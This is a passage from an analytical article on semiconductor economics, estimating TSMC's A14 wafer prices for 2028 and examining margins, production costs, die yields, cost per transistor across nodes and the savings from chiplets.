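| Case | Annual rise in N2's price | A14's premium over N2 in 2028 | A14 wafer | Annual growth from N2's $30,000 in 2025 |
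|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 10% | $38,000 | 8% |
| Middle | 7% | 22% | $45,000 | 14% |
| High | 10% | 25%, plus 10% for extra orders | $55,000 | 22% |

The low case assumes that TSMC returns to the upper end of its 2025 plan and raises its price no more for A14 than it did for N2. Apple might negotiate a price like this. It is reportedly considering Intel as a second supplier, which would give it more bargaining power. Competition from other chipmakers could also push prices down. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus intends to sell 2 nm-class wafers for around $20,000 in 2027, according to Shilov (2026), in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*. That is a third less than TSMC charged for N2 in 2025.

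However, neither rival is likely to affect TSMC's prices much by 2028. Rapidus will compete with N2, not A14, and Shilov doubted it could match TSMC's volumes. DIGITIMES expects TSMC's A14 capacity in 2028 to be at least 7.5 times Intel's capacity on its competing process, 14A. A customer moving a large order away from TSMC would have trouble finding enough wafers elsewhere.

The middle case uses the newspaper's figure of $45,000. If the price of N2 rises by 7% a year and A14 costs 20% more than N2, the top of the range for the previous step, an A14 wafer would cost about $44,000. The estimate is therefore close to what the recent pattern of price rises implies. This is partly luck, since whoever made the estimate in mid-2025 could not have known about the 2027 price increases.

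In the high case, the shortage of advanced wafers continues and TSMC raises its prices in response. N2 would reach $39,900 by 2028. The increases that the Korean outlet ddaily reported for early 2027 make this more plausible, since they would already bring a $30,000 wafer to between $35,000 and $39,000. A14 would then cost 25% more than N2, the same increase as from N5 ($16,000) to N3 ($20,000), which gives a base price of about $50,000. The high case adds another 10%, the lower end of the premium on extra orders that Shilov reported. It therefore estimates what an AI company would pay for an additional wafer it needs quickly, not TSMC's base price.

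Demand for A14 makes the high case more credible than it was in 2025. Sohail wrote that year that no customers had reportedly shown interest in 1.4 nm and that even TSMC's richest clients would hesitate over the price. According to 黃, Wei said in October 2026 that customers were more engaged with A14 than they had been with N2 at the same stage. Wei also told analysts in July that demand would probably stay very strong until 2029 or 2030.

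AI accelerator designers will probably pay prices in the upper half of the range. They will mostly want the costlier A16 or A12 wafers, and are also the customers most likely to exceed their forecasts and pay the premium. The low case fits a large phone maker better.

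## Why each new process costs more: production cost and TSMC's margin

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC spent about 34 cents on production for every dollar of revenue and kept the other 66 cents as gross profit. It does not publish this split for individual nodes, so outsiders can't know how much of the price of a $30,000 N2 wafer or a $45,000 A14 wafer is production cost. But TSMC does tell investors which costs are rising, and it has given them enough numbers to roughly estimate the margin on a new node.

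### More exposures and longer production

When a pattern is too fine for a single exposure, even with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the foundry splits it into two or more patterns and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure adds coating, etching, cleaning and measuring steps, all of which need more machines.

SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, written in 2021 before N3 entered production, estimated that an N3 wafer would need 30 to 35 EUV exposures. At that rate, a factory with ten EUV machines costing $150 million each could process only about 15,000 wafers a month, even with every machine exposing a wafer roughly once a minute, day and night. Over five years the machines would cost:

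$1.5 billion ÷ (15,000 wafers × 60 months) ≈ $1,670 per wafer

That is about 8% of the price of a $20,000 N3 wafer, for one type of machine. It is roughly $50 per exposure, so a node that needed ten more exposures would cost about $500 more per wafer in EUV machines alone. Newer EUV machines are faster but more expensive, so the figure is only a rough guide.

More steps also take more time. According to SemiAnalysis, an N5 wafer took about three months to make and an N3 wafer much longer. A factory that starts 50,000 wafers a month has 150,000 unfinished wafers on its lines if each takes three months, and 200,000 if each takes four. TSMC pays for their materials and processing before it can sell them. Its inventory rose from 74 days' worth at the end of 2025 to 87 days' worth in mid-2026, mostly because of N2. Engineers also wait longer to find out whether a change has improved the yield.

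### Nanosheets, equipment and research

Up to N3, TSMC's transistors had a gate covering three sides of an upright fin of silicon. N2 replaced the fin with nanosheets. To make them, TSMC grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon separated by narrow gaps. It then fills the gaps with insulating material and metal. Some of these steps need tools that add or remove material almost one layer of atoms at a time.

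TSMC has not published a separate figure for the cost of changing to nanosheets. It did say on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the cost of building capacity for 1,000 wafers a month is "substantially higher" for N2 than for N3, and will be higher still for A14. It attributed this to more expensive tools and more complex processing. In July 2026, C.C. Wei added that inflation was raising tool prices.

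Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst pointed out that some of the equipment for N3, which entered production in late 2022, would be fully depreciated by 2027. That implies a period of about five years, or 60 months:

depreciation per wafer = cost of equipment ÷ (monthly capacity × 60 × utilisation)

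Each additional $100 million of equipment per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity adds about $1,670 to the cost of a wafer in a full factory, and about $2,080 at 80% utilisation (the share of capacity in use).

Each new node needs more expensive equipment than the last, but full factories have recently more than offset that expense. In January TSMC expected its total depreciation to grow by a high-teens percentage in 2026, while its revenue is on course to grow by about 44%. Depreciation per dollar of revenue should therefore fall by nearly a fifth this year.

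TSMC spent $30 billion on research in the five years to 2025, compared with $167 billion on factories and equipment. Research does not count as a production cost, so TSMC pays for it out of gross profit. All operating expenses, including research and administration, took 7.8% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which would be about $2,300 for a $30,000 wafer.

### Overseas factories, materials and electricity

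TSMC's factories outside Taiwan cost more to run. TSMC said on its October 2026 earnings call that these factories would lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points over the next several years. That reduces gross profit on every $30,000 of sales by nearly $600 in 2026 and by $900 to $1,200 later.

The margin gap between individual factories is larger than these averages suggest, because TSMC still makes most of its wafers in Taiwan. If overseas factories brought in a fifth of revenue and lowered the company's margin by 3.5 points, their own margin would be 17.5 points below that of the Taiwanese factories (3.5 ÷ 0.2), even after any premium their customers paid. In October, Wei described TSMC's pricing as flexible, depending on the technology and where TSMC makes the wafer, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

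In April 2026 TSMC warned that events in the Middle East were likely to raise the prices of some chemicals and gases, but said it was too early to estimate the effect on profits. It had safety stocks and several suppliers for helium and hydrogen.

Electricity probably adds little to the cost of a wafer. An EUV machine draws on the order of a megawatt, so ten of them processing 15,000 wafers a month use nearly 500 kilowatt-hours per wafer. At 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $75. Even if the whole factory used ten times as much as these machines, electricity would cost around $750 per wafer, or 2.5% of the price of an N2 wafer. Electricity supply is more of a concern. In January Wei told analysts that TSMC needed enough electricity in Taiwan to expand without limits.

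### Backside power delivery

In a conventional chip, electric current enters at the top and passes down through more than a dozen layers of wiring to reach the transistors. It loses voltage on the way. Backside power delivery, which TSMC calls Super Power Rail and will use in A16 and A12, avoids much of that loss as well as freeing space for signal wires. A wafer with this feature goes through six stages:

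1. TSMC builds the transistors on the front of the wafer, as in any other process.
2. It adds the signal wiring above them but leaves out the main power lines.
3. It turns the wafer over and bonds the front to a blank wafer, which serves as a support.
4. It grinds and etches away the original silicon from the back until only a very thin layer remains beneath the transistors.
5. It makes contacts from the back directly to the transistors. These have to line up to within nanometres with structures on the other side, although bonding and thinning have slightly distorted the wafer.
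6. It builds thick power wires on the back and adds the connections to the package.

The extra cost comes from the second wafer, the bonding and thinning, the additional wiring and the dies that these steps ruin. Wider spacing between the wires on the front can offset part of this cost by saving some exposures. Thinning also removes silicon that would otherwise help to spread heat.

### Why TSMC is waiting for High-NA EUV

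ASML's newest EUV machines have a higher numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. A higher NA makes finer patterns possible:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ NA

Here k is a factor that depends on the rest of the process. The newer machines, called High-NA, raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. With the same light and k, this shrinks the smallest feature by 40%. A single High-NA exposure can therefore replace two or more ordinary ones, along with the steps between them.

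Whether this saves money depends on how much each exposure costs. If a High-NA machine cost twice as much as a standard one and worked at the same speed, each exposure would cost twice as much. Each High-NA exposure would then have to replace at least two ordinary exposures, or one exposure and many other steps, to break even. According to CNA's *魏哲家：台積有買High-NA EUV 暫未量產因成本高* (2026), Wei told shareholders in June that TSMC had bought High-NA equipment but was keeping it out of production because of its cost.

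The machines can also expose only half the usual area of the wafer at once, a little over 400 square millimetres, because their optics shrink the pattern on a standard 6-inch mask (also called a reticle) twice as much in one direction as in the other. TSMC would have to join two exposures to print a single large AI accelerator die, and any misalignment at the seam could ruin the die. In July Wei said that TSMC included the smaller exposure area in its calculation of manufacturing costs.

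ASML and TSMC plan to solve this with 12-inch masks. 三立新聞網's *快訊／宣佈了！ 台積攜艾司摩爾EUV新合作* reported that the larger format would remove the need to join exposures and raise both productivity and yield. *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers* (Huang, 2026) reports that TSMC will use High-NA in volume production from 2030, set up a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and be fully ready to use them by 2033. TSMC may therefore have High-NA in production for about three years without the masks that suit the largest AI dies.

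Wei said in October that by 2030 High-NA EUV would be close to mature and cheap enough for volume production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* names A10 or A11 as the likely first process. TSMC plans to introduce A16, A14, A13 and A12 earlier, so the $45,000 estimate should not include the cost of High-NA machines, but it has to cover the extra exposures TSMC needs without them.

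### TSMC's gross margin

A product's price follows from its production cost and the seller's gross margin:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a 50% margin, the price is twice the cost, and at 75% it is four times. Each additional point of margin raises the price by more than the one before.

TSMC's margin has risen quickly. In 2021, according to SemiAnalysis, its long-term goal was a margin of 50% or higher. In January 2026 TSMC said it could achieve 56% or higher on average over good and bad years. By then its actual margin was already well above that. TSMC (2025) reported 58.6% for the second quarter of 2025, and the margin rose to 59.5% in the third, according to the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025).

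| Period | Gross margin | Revenue per dollar of production cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | 56.1% | $2.28 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 58.6% | $2.42 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 59.5% | $2.47 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 62.3% | $2.65 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 66.2% | $2.96 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 67.7% | $3.10 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 66.4% | $2.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 65–67% | $2.86–3.03 |

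Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to make. At a margin of 53%, halfway between TSMC's two goals, it sells for about $21,300. At 66% it sells for about $29,400, which is 38% more (0.47 ÷ 0.34 = 1.38). That rise in margin has the same effect on the price as a 38% increase in production cost at a constant margin.

TSMC need not have raised its prices by 38%, because a 28% fall in costs at unchanged prices would have increased the margin by just as much. TSMC attributes most of the recent increase in its margin to lower costs and fuller factories. In the first quarter of 2026, it also benefited from the exchange rate, since it sells mainly in US dollars and pays many of its costs in Taiwan dollars.

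Price increases probably contributed too. TSMC reportedly raised prices on its advanced nodes by 3 to 5% in January 2026, and its margin rose by 3.9 points that quarter. Advanced nodes account for about three quarters of wafer revenue, so a 4% increase on them would raise the average price by 3%. With costs unchanged, that would lift the margin from 62.3% to 63.4%, or about 1.1 of the 3.9 points.

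### The margin on a new node

TSMC's company-wide margin can be a poor guide to the margin on A14. TSMC has to install a new node's equipment and start depreciating it before it sells many wafers, and yields are lowest at the beginning. In July 2026 TSMC expected N2 to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 points in the third quarter. The margin fell by only 1.3 points because other improvements offset part of the effect. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) also linked the fall to larger shipments of 2 nm chips.

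The forecast makes it possible to estimate N2's own margin:

new node's margin = margin on everything else − (reduction in total margin ÷ new node's share of revenue)

N2 made up 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter. If it lowered the company-wide margin by 3 points to 66.4%, the margin on everything else was 69.4% and the margin on N2 was about 32% (69.4 − 3 ÷ 0.08). If it lowered the company-wide margin by 4 points, N2's margin was about 20%. At $30,000 a wafer, these N2 margins imply production costs of $20,400 to $23,900, compared with $10,100 at the company-wide margin.

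The estimate is rough because it relies on a forecast. The margin would be even lower after accounting for TSMC's packaging sales, which put N2's share of total revenue somewhat below 8%. The estimate also includes depreciation on equipment that was not yet fully in use, so the cost per wafer should drop sharply as production grows. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* records that TSMC expected N2 to be more profitable than N3 in the long run, despite its low initial margin.

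In April 2026 TSMC expected N3's margin to reach the company average in the second half of the year, nearly four years after production began. TSMC's chief financial officer said that a node's margins are "generally very high" once its equipment is fully depreciated.

If A14 follows the same pattern, TSMC could charge $45,000 and still earn much less than 66% on the first wafers:

| Margin on A14 | Production cost of a $45,000 wafer |
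|---|---|
| 25%, similar to N2 in its first year | $33,750 |
| 45% | $24,750 |
| 66%, the recent company average | $15,300 |

The same wafer price is consistent with production costs that differ by more than a factor of two, so a high launch price is weak evidence that TSMC is overcharging. Customers who wait for production costs to fall will benefit only if TSMC passes on the savings.

### Rising costs or pricing power

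TSMC attributes its prices to rising costs and the need to pay for future factories. It has to commit money to factories years before it knows how much it will sell, and a slump would leave it with equipment that loses value even when idle. If revenue fell by 20% and production costs stayed the same, a margin of 66% would drop to 57.5%, close to TSMC's long-term goal of 56%. To average 56% over good and bad years, TSMC has to earn more than that in the good ones.

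The current shortage also supports TSMC's account. Wei said in July that the gap between demand and supply was "very big", which suggests that many customers would pay more. Wei also joked about envying a memory maker's gross margin of 86%. To reach that margin at its second-quarter costs, TSMC would have to charge 2.3 times as much (0.323 ÷ 0.14).

Others think TSMC has almost no competition and has begun to use that position. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources heard the company assert its bargaining power more and more explicitly on the October earnings call. In 2021, SemiAnalysis had argued that TSMC would earn its target margin whatever its costs. In July 2026, a JPMorgan analyst suggested to Wei that a leading-edge foundry should be more profitable than a memory maker because it has fewer competitors.

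TSMC's own targets give this view some support. Wei called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic" as early as 2021, when the goal was a margin of 50%, so TSMC has used the phrase at very different levels of profit. At its third-quarter costs, TSMC could have charged 24% less and still earned a margin of 56%. Its return on equity, the annual profit as a share of shareholders' money, was 45.5% that quarter, compared with a long-term goal in the high twenties.

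The price of N3 is a better test of whether TSMC's prices follow its costs than the price of a new node. Some N3 equipment will be fully depreciated in 2027, which should make the wafers it produces cheaper to make. But TSMC reportedly plans to raise prices on its advanced nodes that year. This may be partly because it is adding N3 factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, whose new equipment it will have to depreciate from the start. In a competitive market, customers could still expect to receive some of the savings from older equipment. They apparently did before 2019, when wafers became cheaper as their node aged.

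Rising costs therefore explain much of the high price of a new node, while pricing power better explains why wafers no longer get cheaper afterwards. TSMC's restraint on price does not rule out such power, since a company with few competitors has good reason to charge less than it could if higher prices would push its largest customers to invest in an alternative.

### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel are the only other companies offering comparable processes at significant scale. Samsung has a 2 nm process, and Intel is developing 14A to compete with A14. Both have money to spend on winning customers. An analyst on TSMC's July call pointed to Samsung's large memory profits and the US government's support for Intel.

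Neither Samsung nor Intel is clearly behind TSMC in adopting new techniques. Samsung began making transistors with the gate on all sides in 2022, three years before TSMC, and Intel was the first to bring backside power into production. *Intel опередила TSMC на несколько лет* (MPAK, 2026) puts Intel several years ahead in adopting High-NA, and *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* (Leong, 2026) reports that Samsung has committed to it too. TSMC has still raised its prices. Customers pay for working chips delivered on time, so yield and volume matter more to them than which foundry used a technique first.

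A rival foundry's lower yield can cancel out a large discount. If 80% of the dies on a $30,000 TSMC wafer worked but only 50% on a rival's wafer did, the rival would have to charge $18,750 per wafer to match TSMC's cost per working die (30,000 × 50 ÷ 80). This assumes that both wafers hold the same number of dies and that the working dies are equally good. A customer that switched to the rival would also have to pay to redesign its chip, because each foundry has its own design rules.

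Switching also takes years. In January Wei estimated that a customer needs two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully and design a product, then one to two more to increase production. By that estimate, a company that began work on 14A at the end of 2026 would get large volumes between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but TSMC's own customers also have to start working with it two to three years in advance.

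Intel could take some packaging work sooner with EMIB-T, its alternative to CoWoS. When analysts asked Wei in July whether EMIB-T threatened TSMC, he welcomed it because TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth. If Intel packages more accelerators, their designers can buy more TSMC wafers, so this competition may even support wafer prices.

For A14 in 2028, TSMC's rivals are more useful to customers as a bargaining threat than as a source of wafers. Apple could use this threat, and so could Nvidia, which an analyst on the January call also named as a possible partner for Intel. A smaller chip designer that needs accelerators as soon as possible has much less leverage.

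The threat may affect TSMC's capacity more than its prices. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. The company was also discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on the condition that TSMC would run the plant. More capacity would eventually ease the shortage that lets TSMC raise its prices, but such an agreement would also turn a possible competitor into a factory that TSMC runs.

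## From wafer to die: the cost of a transistor

A $45,000 wafer has room for about 64 dies of the size used in AI accelerators. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $1,170, compared with about $440 on a $17,000 wafer. But an A14 die of the same size holds more transistors, and N2 wafers will probably cost more by 2028, so a transistor should then cost about as much on A14 as on N2 if their yields are similar.

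### Dies per wafer

Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too high a number, because rectangular dies leave gaps around the edge of a circle. A common approximation, which *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) applies to smart-card chips, subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off:

N = π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

N is the number of whole dies, d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and A is the area of one die in square millimetres. The subtracted term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. For an 800 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer:

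N = 70,686 ÷ 800 − 942 ÷ 40 = 88.4 − 23.6 ≈ 64

The edge therefore wastes about 27% of the wafer. For a 100 mm² phone chip it wastes only 9%, so a phone maker gets more usable silicon from the same wafer. The usable share is slightly lower in practice for both, since the saw needs some space between dies.

### Yield

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, calculate the yield with the negative binomial formula:

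Y = (1 + D × A ÷ α)^(−α)

Y is the share of dies that work, D is the average number of defects per square centimetre, and A is the die's area, now in square centimetres. A lower α means that defects cluster more. Clustering raises the yield, because several defects on one die ruin only that die. If α is very large, the defects are independent and the formula becomes Y = e^(−DA).

With α set at 3, an 800 mm² die has a yield of 60% when the defect density, D, is 0.07. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) gives a D of 0.09 for TSMC's N7 and estimates that about 60% of 510 mm² dies would work. At the same D, the yield of an 800 mm² die would be 52%. Epoch AI assumes a yield of between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%, for Nvidia's B200 accelerator. The B200 contains two dies of about 800 mm², made on an N5-family process at an estimated $17,000 per wafer.

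The formula can understate how many dies a designer can sell. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), a tool for estimating chip costs, counts only the part of the die where a defect would cause a fault. It sets this part at 70% of the area for a 3 nm chip and 50% for a 40 nm chip, whose coarser circuits are less vulnerable. Designers also include spare circuits. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has 144 processing blocks on its die but uses at most 132, so Nvidia can still sell a die with a few faulty blocks.

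The yield of a small test circuit is a poor guide to the yield of a large die. The memory cells in TSMC's 256-megabit test array for A14 cover only 4.6 mm², at 0.017 square micrometres each. Even if supporting circuits bring the total to 7 mm², the reported yield of close to 90% implies about 1.5 defects per square centimetre. At that density, fewer than 1% of 800 mm² dies would be free of defects. TSMC still has time to reduce defects before 2028, and spare memory cells can replace some faulty ones.

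### The cost of a good die

In these symbols, the cost per good die (C) is:

C = P ÷ (N × Y)

Here P is the wafer price. At 60% yield, 64 dies give about 38 good ones. The table varies the defect density for the same 800 mm² die:

| Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die, $17,000 wafer | Cost per good die, $45,000 wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 69% | 44 | $390 | $1,020 |
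| 0.07 | 60% | 38 | $440 | $1,170 |
| 0.10 | 49% | 31 | $540 | $1,430 |
| 0.15 | 36% | 23 | $730 | $1,930 |
| 0.20 | 28% | 18 | $960 | $2,530 |

A new process usually has more defects than a mature one, so at first the cost of a good die rises by a larger percentage than the wafer price. Suppose that in 2028 an N2 wafer costs $36,800 and has 0.07 defects per square centimetre, while an A14 wafer costs $45,000 and has 0.10. The A14 wafer costs 22% more, but each good 800 mm² die costs 49% more ($1,430 instead of $960).

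The same defect density ruins a much smaller share of small dies. At 0.10 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of 100 mm² phone chips would work. This helps explain why phone makers usually adopt a new node first and designers of large AI chips follow.

### Cost per transistor from N2 to A14

If yields are equal, only the wafer price and the density affect the cost of a transistor:

change in cost per transistor = (A14 price ÷ N2 price) ÷ (A14 density ÷ N2 density) − 1

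The table applies A14's density gains over N2, about 20% for a whole chip and 23% for logic alone, to the low, middle and high price cases. The larger gain for logic gives the lower cost in each range:

| A14 wafer price | Compared with N2 at $30,000 in 2025 | Compared with N2's expected price in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| $38,000 (low) | 3 to 6% higher | 8 to 11% lower |
| $45,000 (middle) | 22 to 25% higher | 0 to 2% higher |
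| $55,000 (high) | 49 to 53% higher | 12 to 15% higher |

At 2028 prices, A14 transistors will cost almost the same as N2 transistors in the middle case. But a designer who bought N2 wafers in 2025 will pay over 20% more per transistor in 2028, whether they stay on N2 or move to A14, because N2's price will have risen.

The high case includes a 10% premium for extra orders. If TSMC charged the same premium on extra N2 wafers, A14's transistors would cost only 2 to 4% more than N2's. If A14 wafers instead cost 10 to 20% more than N2 wafers, the same increase customers reportedly paid to move from N3 to N2, A14's transistors would cost up to 11% less than N2's at the low end of that range and about the same at the high end.

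Yield could easily outweigh these small differences. If 49% of A14 dies and 60% of N2 dies worked, the gap would add 22% to the cost of each working A14 transistor relative to N2 in every case. A large AI chip would therefore probably cost more per transistor on A14 than on N2 in A14's first year, even if the wafer price rose no faster than transistor density.

### Memory and analogue circuits

TSMC's figure for whole-chip density assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware. This mix is close to that of real chips. In a 2024 presentation published by SemiWiki, Scotten Jones of TechInsights reported measurements of ten chips made on 7 and 5 nm-class processes. Logic took up slightly less than half of the area and memory slightly less than a third.

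SRAM has been much harder to shrink than logic. Each cell usually stores one bit in a loop of four transistors and uses two more to read and write it. As these transistors shrink, manufacturing variations make them differ more from one another. A chip has hundreds of millions of cells, so even a rare mismatch can make some of them lose data or fail to switch. Engineers have also increased logic density by rearranging circuits and using fewer fins per transistor, but SRAM cells were already close to the minimum.

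快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) reports that TSMC's densest SRAM cell stayed at about 0.021 square micrometres from N5 through N3 and N2. Over the same period, the wafer price rose from $16,000 to $30,000, so the silicon for one bit of SRAM costs almost 90% more on N2 than on N5. A14's cell would be over 19% smaller, the first substantial reduction in about eight years.

Analogue circuits handle continuously varying signals, such as those on the chip's connections to the outside world. They shrink less than logic circuits when a foundry prints finer features, partly because larger transistors produce less electrical noise and match one another better. Circuits that drive external wires must also carry more current and withstand higher voltages. Jones found that the transistors for these connections are so big that each costs more than a logic transistor, even on a cheap 16 nm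 wafer.

According to published figures, A14 has 23% denser logic, 19% smaller SRAM cells and 20% higher whole-chip density than N2. This implies that its analogue circuits are roughly 9% denser. If SRAM had not shrunk, the whole chip would be only about 12% denser. The renewed shrinking of SRAM is therefore a major reason why A14's transistors might cost no more than N2's.

### The dispute over 28 nm

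In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. Moore's law was originally about cost as well as size, and several analysts think that in this form it ended with the 28 nm node.

Or-Bach (2014) made this argument before TSMC's later nodes entered production. More expensive lithography was raising the wafer price, and the parts of a chip that scaled poorly were limiting the gain in density. Or-Bach cited a chart in which logic could become four times as dense while usable SRAM gained only about 10%. Another estimate put SRAM at over 65% of an average chip's area. Wires also became slower on finer nodes, so designers had to add circuits to boost the signals, which used up some of the space saved.

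This argument depends heavily on how much of the chip is memory. Suppose logic becomes four times as dense, SRAM gains 10% and other circuits don't shrink. A chip with 65% SRAM, 25% logic and 10% other circuits becomes 33% denser. With the 50% logic and 30% SRAM that TSMC uses, the chip becomes 67% denser, so the wafer price can rise twice as much before the cost per transistor rises. Or-Bach also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, as head of MonolithIC 3D, a company promoting stacked circuits as an alternative to smaller ones.

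Milind Shah of Google reached a similar conclusion at the IEDM chip conference in December 2023. Or-Bach quotes Shah's finding that the usual reduction in transistor cost had "stalled at 28 nm". Until 28 nm, each generation had cut the cost by about 30%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's graph shows the cost of 100 million transistors staying flat or rising after 28 nm.

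A simple division of wafer price by density gives a different result. Live in the Future, a small website, combined estimated wafer prices with published transistor densities:

| Node | Wafer price | Million transistors per mm² | Cost per billion transistors | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 | 15.3 | $2.77 | |
| 16 nm | $4,600 | 28.9 | $2.25 | −19% |
| N10 | $6,000 | 48.2 | $1.76 | −22% |
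| N7 | $10,000 | 91.2 | $1.55 | −12% |
| N5 | $16,000 | 171.3 | $1.32 | −15% |
| N3 | $20,000 | 291.8 | $0.97 | −27% |
| N2 | $30,000 | 358.5 | $1.18 | +22% |

On these figures, the cost fell by an average of 19% per generation between 28 nm and N3, less than the 31 to 44% the site calculated for the three steps before 28 nm. The increase at N2 depends on the N3 wafer price used. At the $25,000 to $27,000 reported for an N3 wafer in late 2025, a billion N3 transistors would cost $1.21 to $1.31, and moving to N2 would lower the cost by 2 to 10%.

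Apple's phone chips also became cheaper per transistor. Ben Bajarin's figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, show the number of transistors rising from 1 billion in the 28 nm A7 to 20 billion in the 3 nm A18 Pro, while the die stayed between 80 and 125 mm². If both dies measured 100 mm², the silicon for a billion transistors would have cost about $7 in the A7 and $1.25 in the A18 Pro, without counting failed dies. Even if the A7's die was the smallest in that range and the A18 Pro's the largest, the cost fell by over 70%. But density grew fastest on the older nodes, and its growth slowed between the A16 and the A18 Pro, mainly because of SRAM.

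In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 on N5 and will cost about $11 on A16. The A16 estimate ranges from the high single digits to the low teens, and Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than about the exact amount.

The $5.40 figure is plausible. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on an 814 mm² die from the N5 family. At $16,000 per wafer and 60% yield, a die of about this size costs $417, or $5.20 per billion transistors. Live in the Future gives only a quarter of that for N5 because it assumes the whole wafer is usable and has the maximum transistor density. The H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with a maximum of 171 million, and its manufacturer also pays for the unusable edge of the wafer and the dies that fail.

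The A16 figure is harder to check. If the wafer price rises from $16,000 to $45,000 and the cost per transistor doubles, each A16 wafer must have only about 1.4 times as many working transistors as an N5 wafer. That is a small gain over three generations, so Bajarin probably assumes a lower yield on A16. If so, some of the increase in cost per transistor should disappear as the process matures.

In *Do wafer costs decline as a node matures?*, a discussion on a chip-industry forum, Tanj recalled that Intel used to argue that new nodes look expensive only because they carry a temporary premium. Improving yields still support this argument, but TSMC's annual price rises weaken it. Jones's cost model also predicted that logic transistors would cost more at 2 nm, because the first nanosheet process would shrink them only modestly. Jones expected a larger shrink at the next node.

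The evidence suggests that logic transistors kept getting cheaper after 28 nm, though more slowly than before, until about N3. SRAM became more expensive from N5 onwards. Shah's flat line may come from a different mix of circuits or different wafer costs. For large AI chips, the cost per transistor has probably stopped falling, and on A14 it is more likely to stay level or rise than to fall by the 30% that designers once expected.

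### Why designers still move to new nodes

A new node can be worth buying for its speed and power savings alone, and A16 is the clearest example. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) lists A16 as 8 to 10% faster than N2P or as using 15 to 20% less power, with only 8 to 10% higher density. If an A16 wafer costs $45,000 in 2027 and an N2 wafer costs $34,300, each transistor will cost around 20% more on A16 than on N2.

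A16's power savings could pay for its higher price. Suppose an accelerator has two 800 mm² dies that together draw 1,000 watts and run continuously for five years. Cutting that power by 15 to 20% would save 6,600 to 8,800 kilowatt-hours, worth about $530 to $700 at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour. At equal yields of 60%, the two A16 dies would cost about $560 more than the two N2 dies.

A data centre with a limited electricity supply gains more from efficient chips than the saving on its bill. If each operation takes 15 to 20% less energy, the logic dies can perform 18 to 25% more operations with the same supply. Bajarin argues that AI companies now judge chips by measures such as computing output per watt and revenue per cluster, and will accept more expensive transistors if the whole system earns enough.

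Besides affecting cost, higher density lets designers add transistors without enlarging the die. Many AI dies are already close to the one-reticle limit of 858 mm². An 800 mm² die on A14 would hold as many transistors as a 960 mm² die on N2, which would be too large to make in one piece. Keeping more circuits on one die also saves some of the time and energy needed to move data between dies.

### Chiplets

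Designers can reduce the cost of using a new node by dividing a chip into chiplets, smaller dies that work together in one package, so that each defect ruins less silicon. On a $45,000 wafer with 0.10 defects per square centimetre, one 800 mm² die costs about $1,430. Four 200 mm² chiplets would cost about $710 in total, or $810 if each needed 10% more area to connect to the others.

Chiplets also allow a designer to use the newest process only where it helps most. An 800 mm² N2 design with half its area in logic would shrink to 667 mm² if moved to A14 as a single die, and would cost about $1,030. The designer could instead put only the logic on A14 and keep the memory and analogue circuits on N5, where SRAM cells are no larger than on N2. The two dies would together cost about $650, assuming 10% more area for connections, and an N5 process with a wafer price of $25,000 and 0.07 defects per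 square centimetre.

Of the $380 saved, about $220 comes from smaller dies and $160 from the older process. The actual saving would be smaller, because some memory has to stay beside the logic for speed. Stacking can shorten the distance between the two dies. IT之家 reports that A14 will support stacked dies with connections 4.5 micrometres apart.

A separate memory die could also use a simpler process. Jones models SRAM wafers with only four layers of metal wiring, because memory has a regular layout. He expects chiplets to reduce cost only once, since dividing a chip doesn't make the transistors on later nodes any cheaper.

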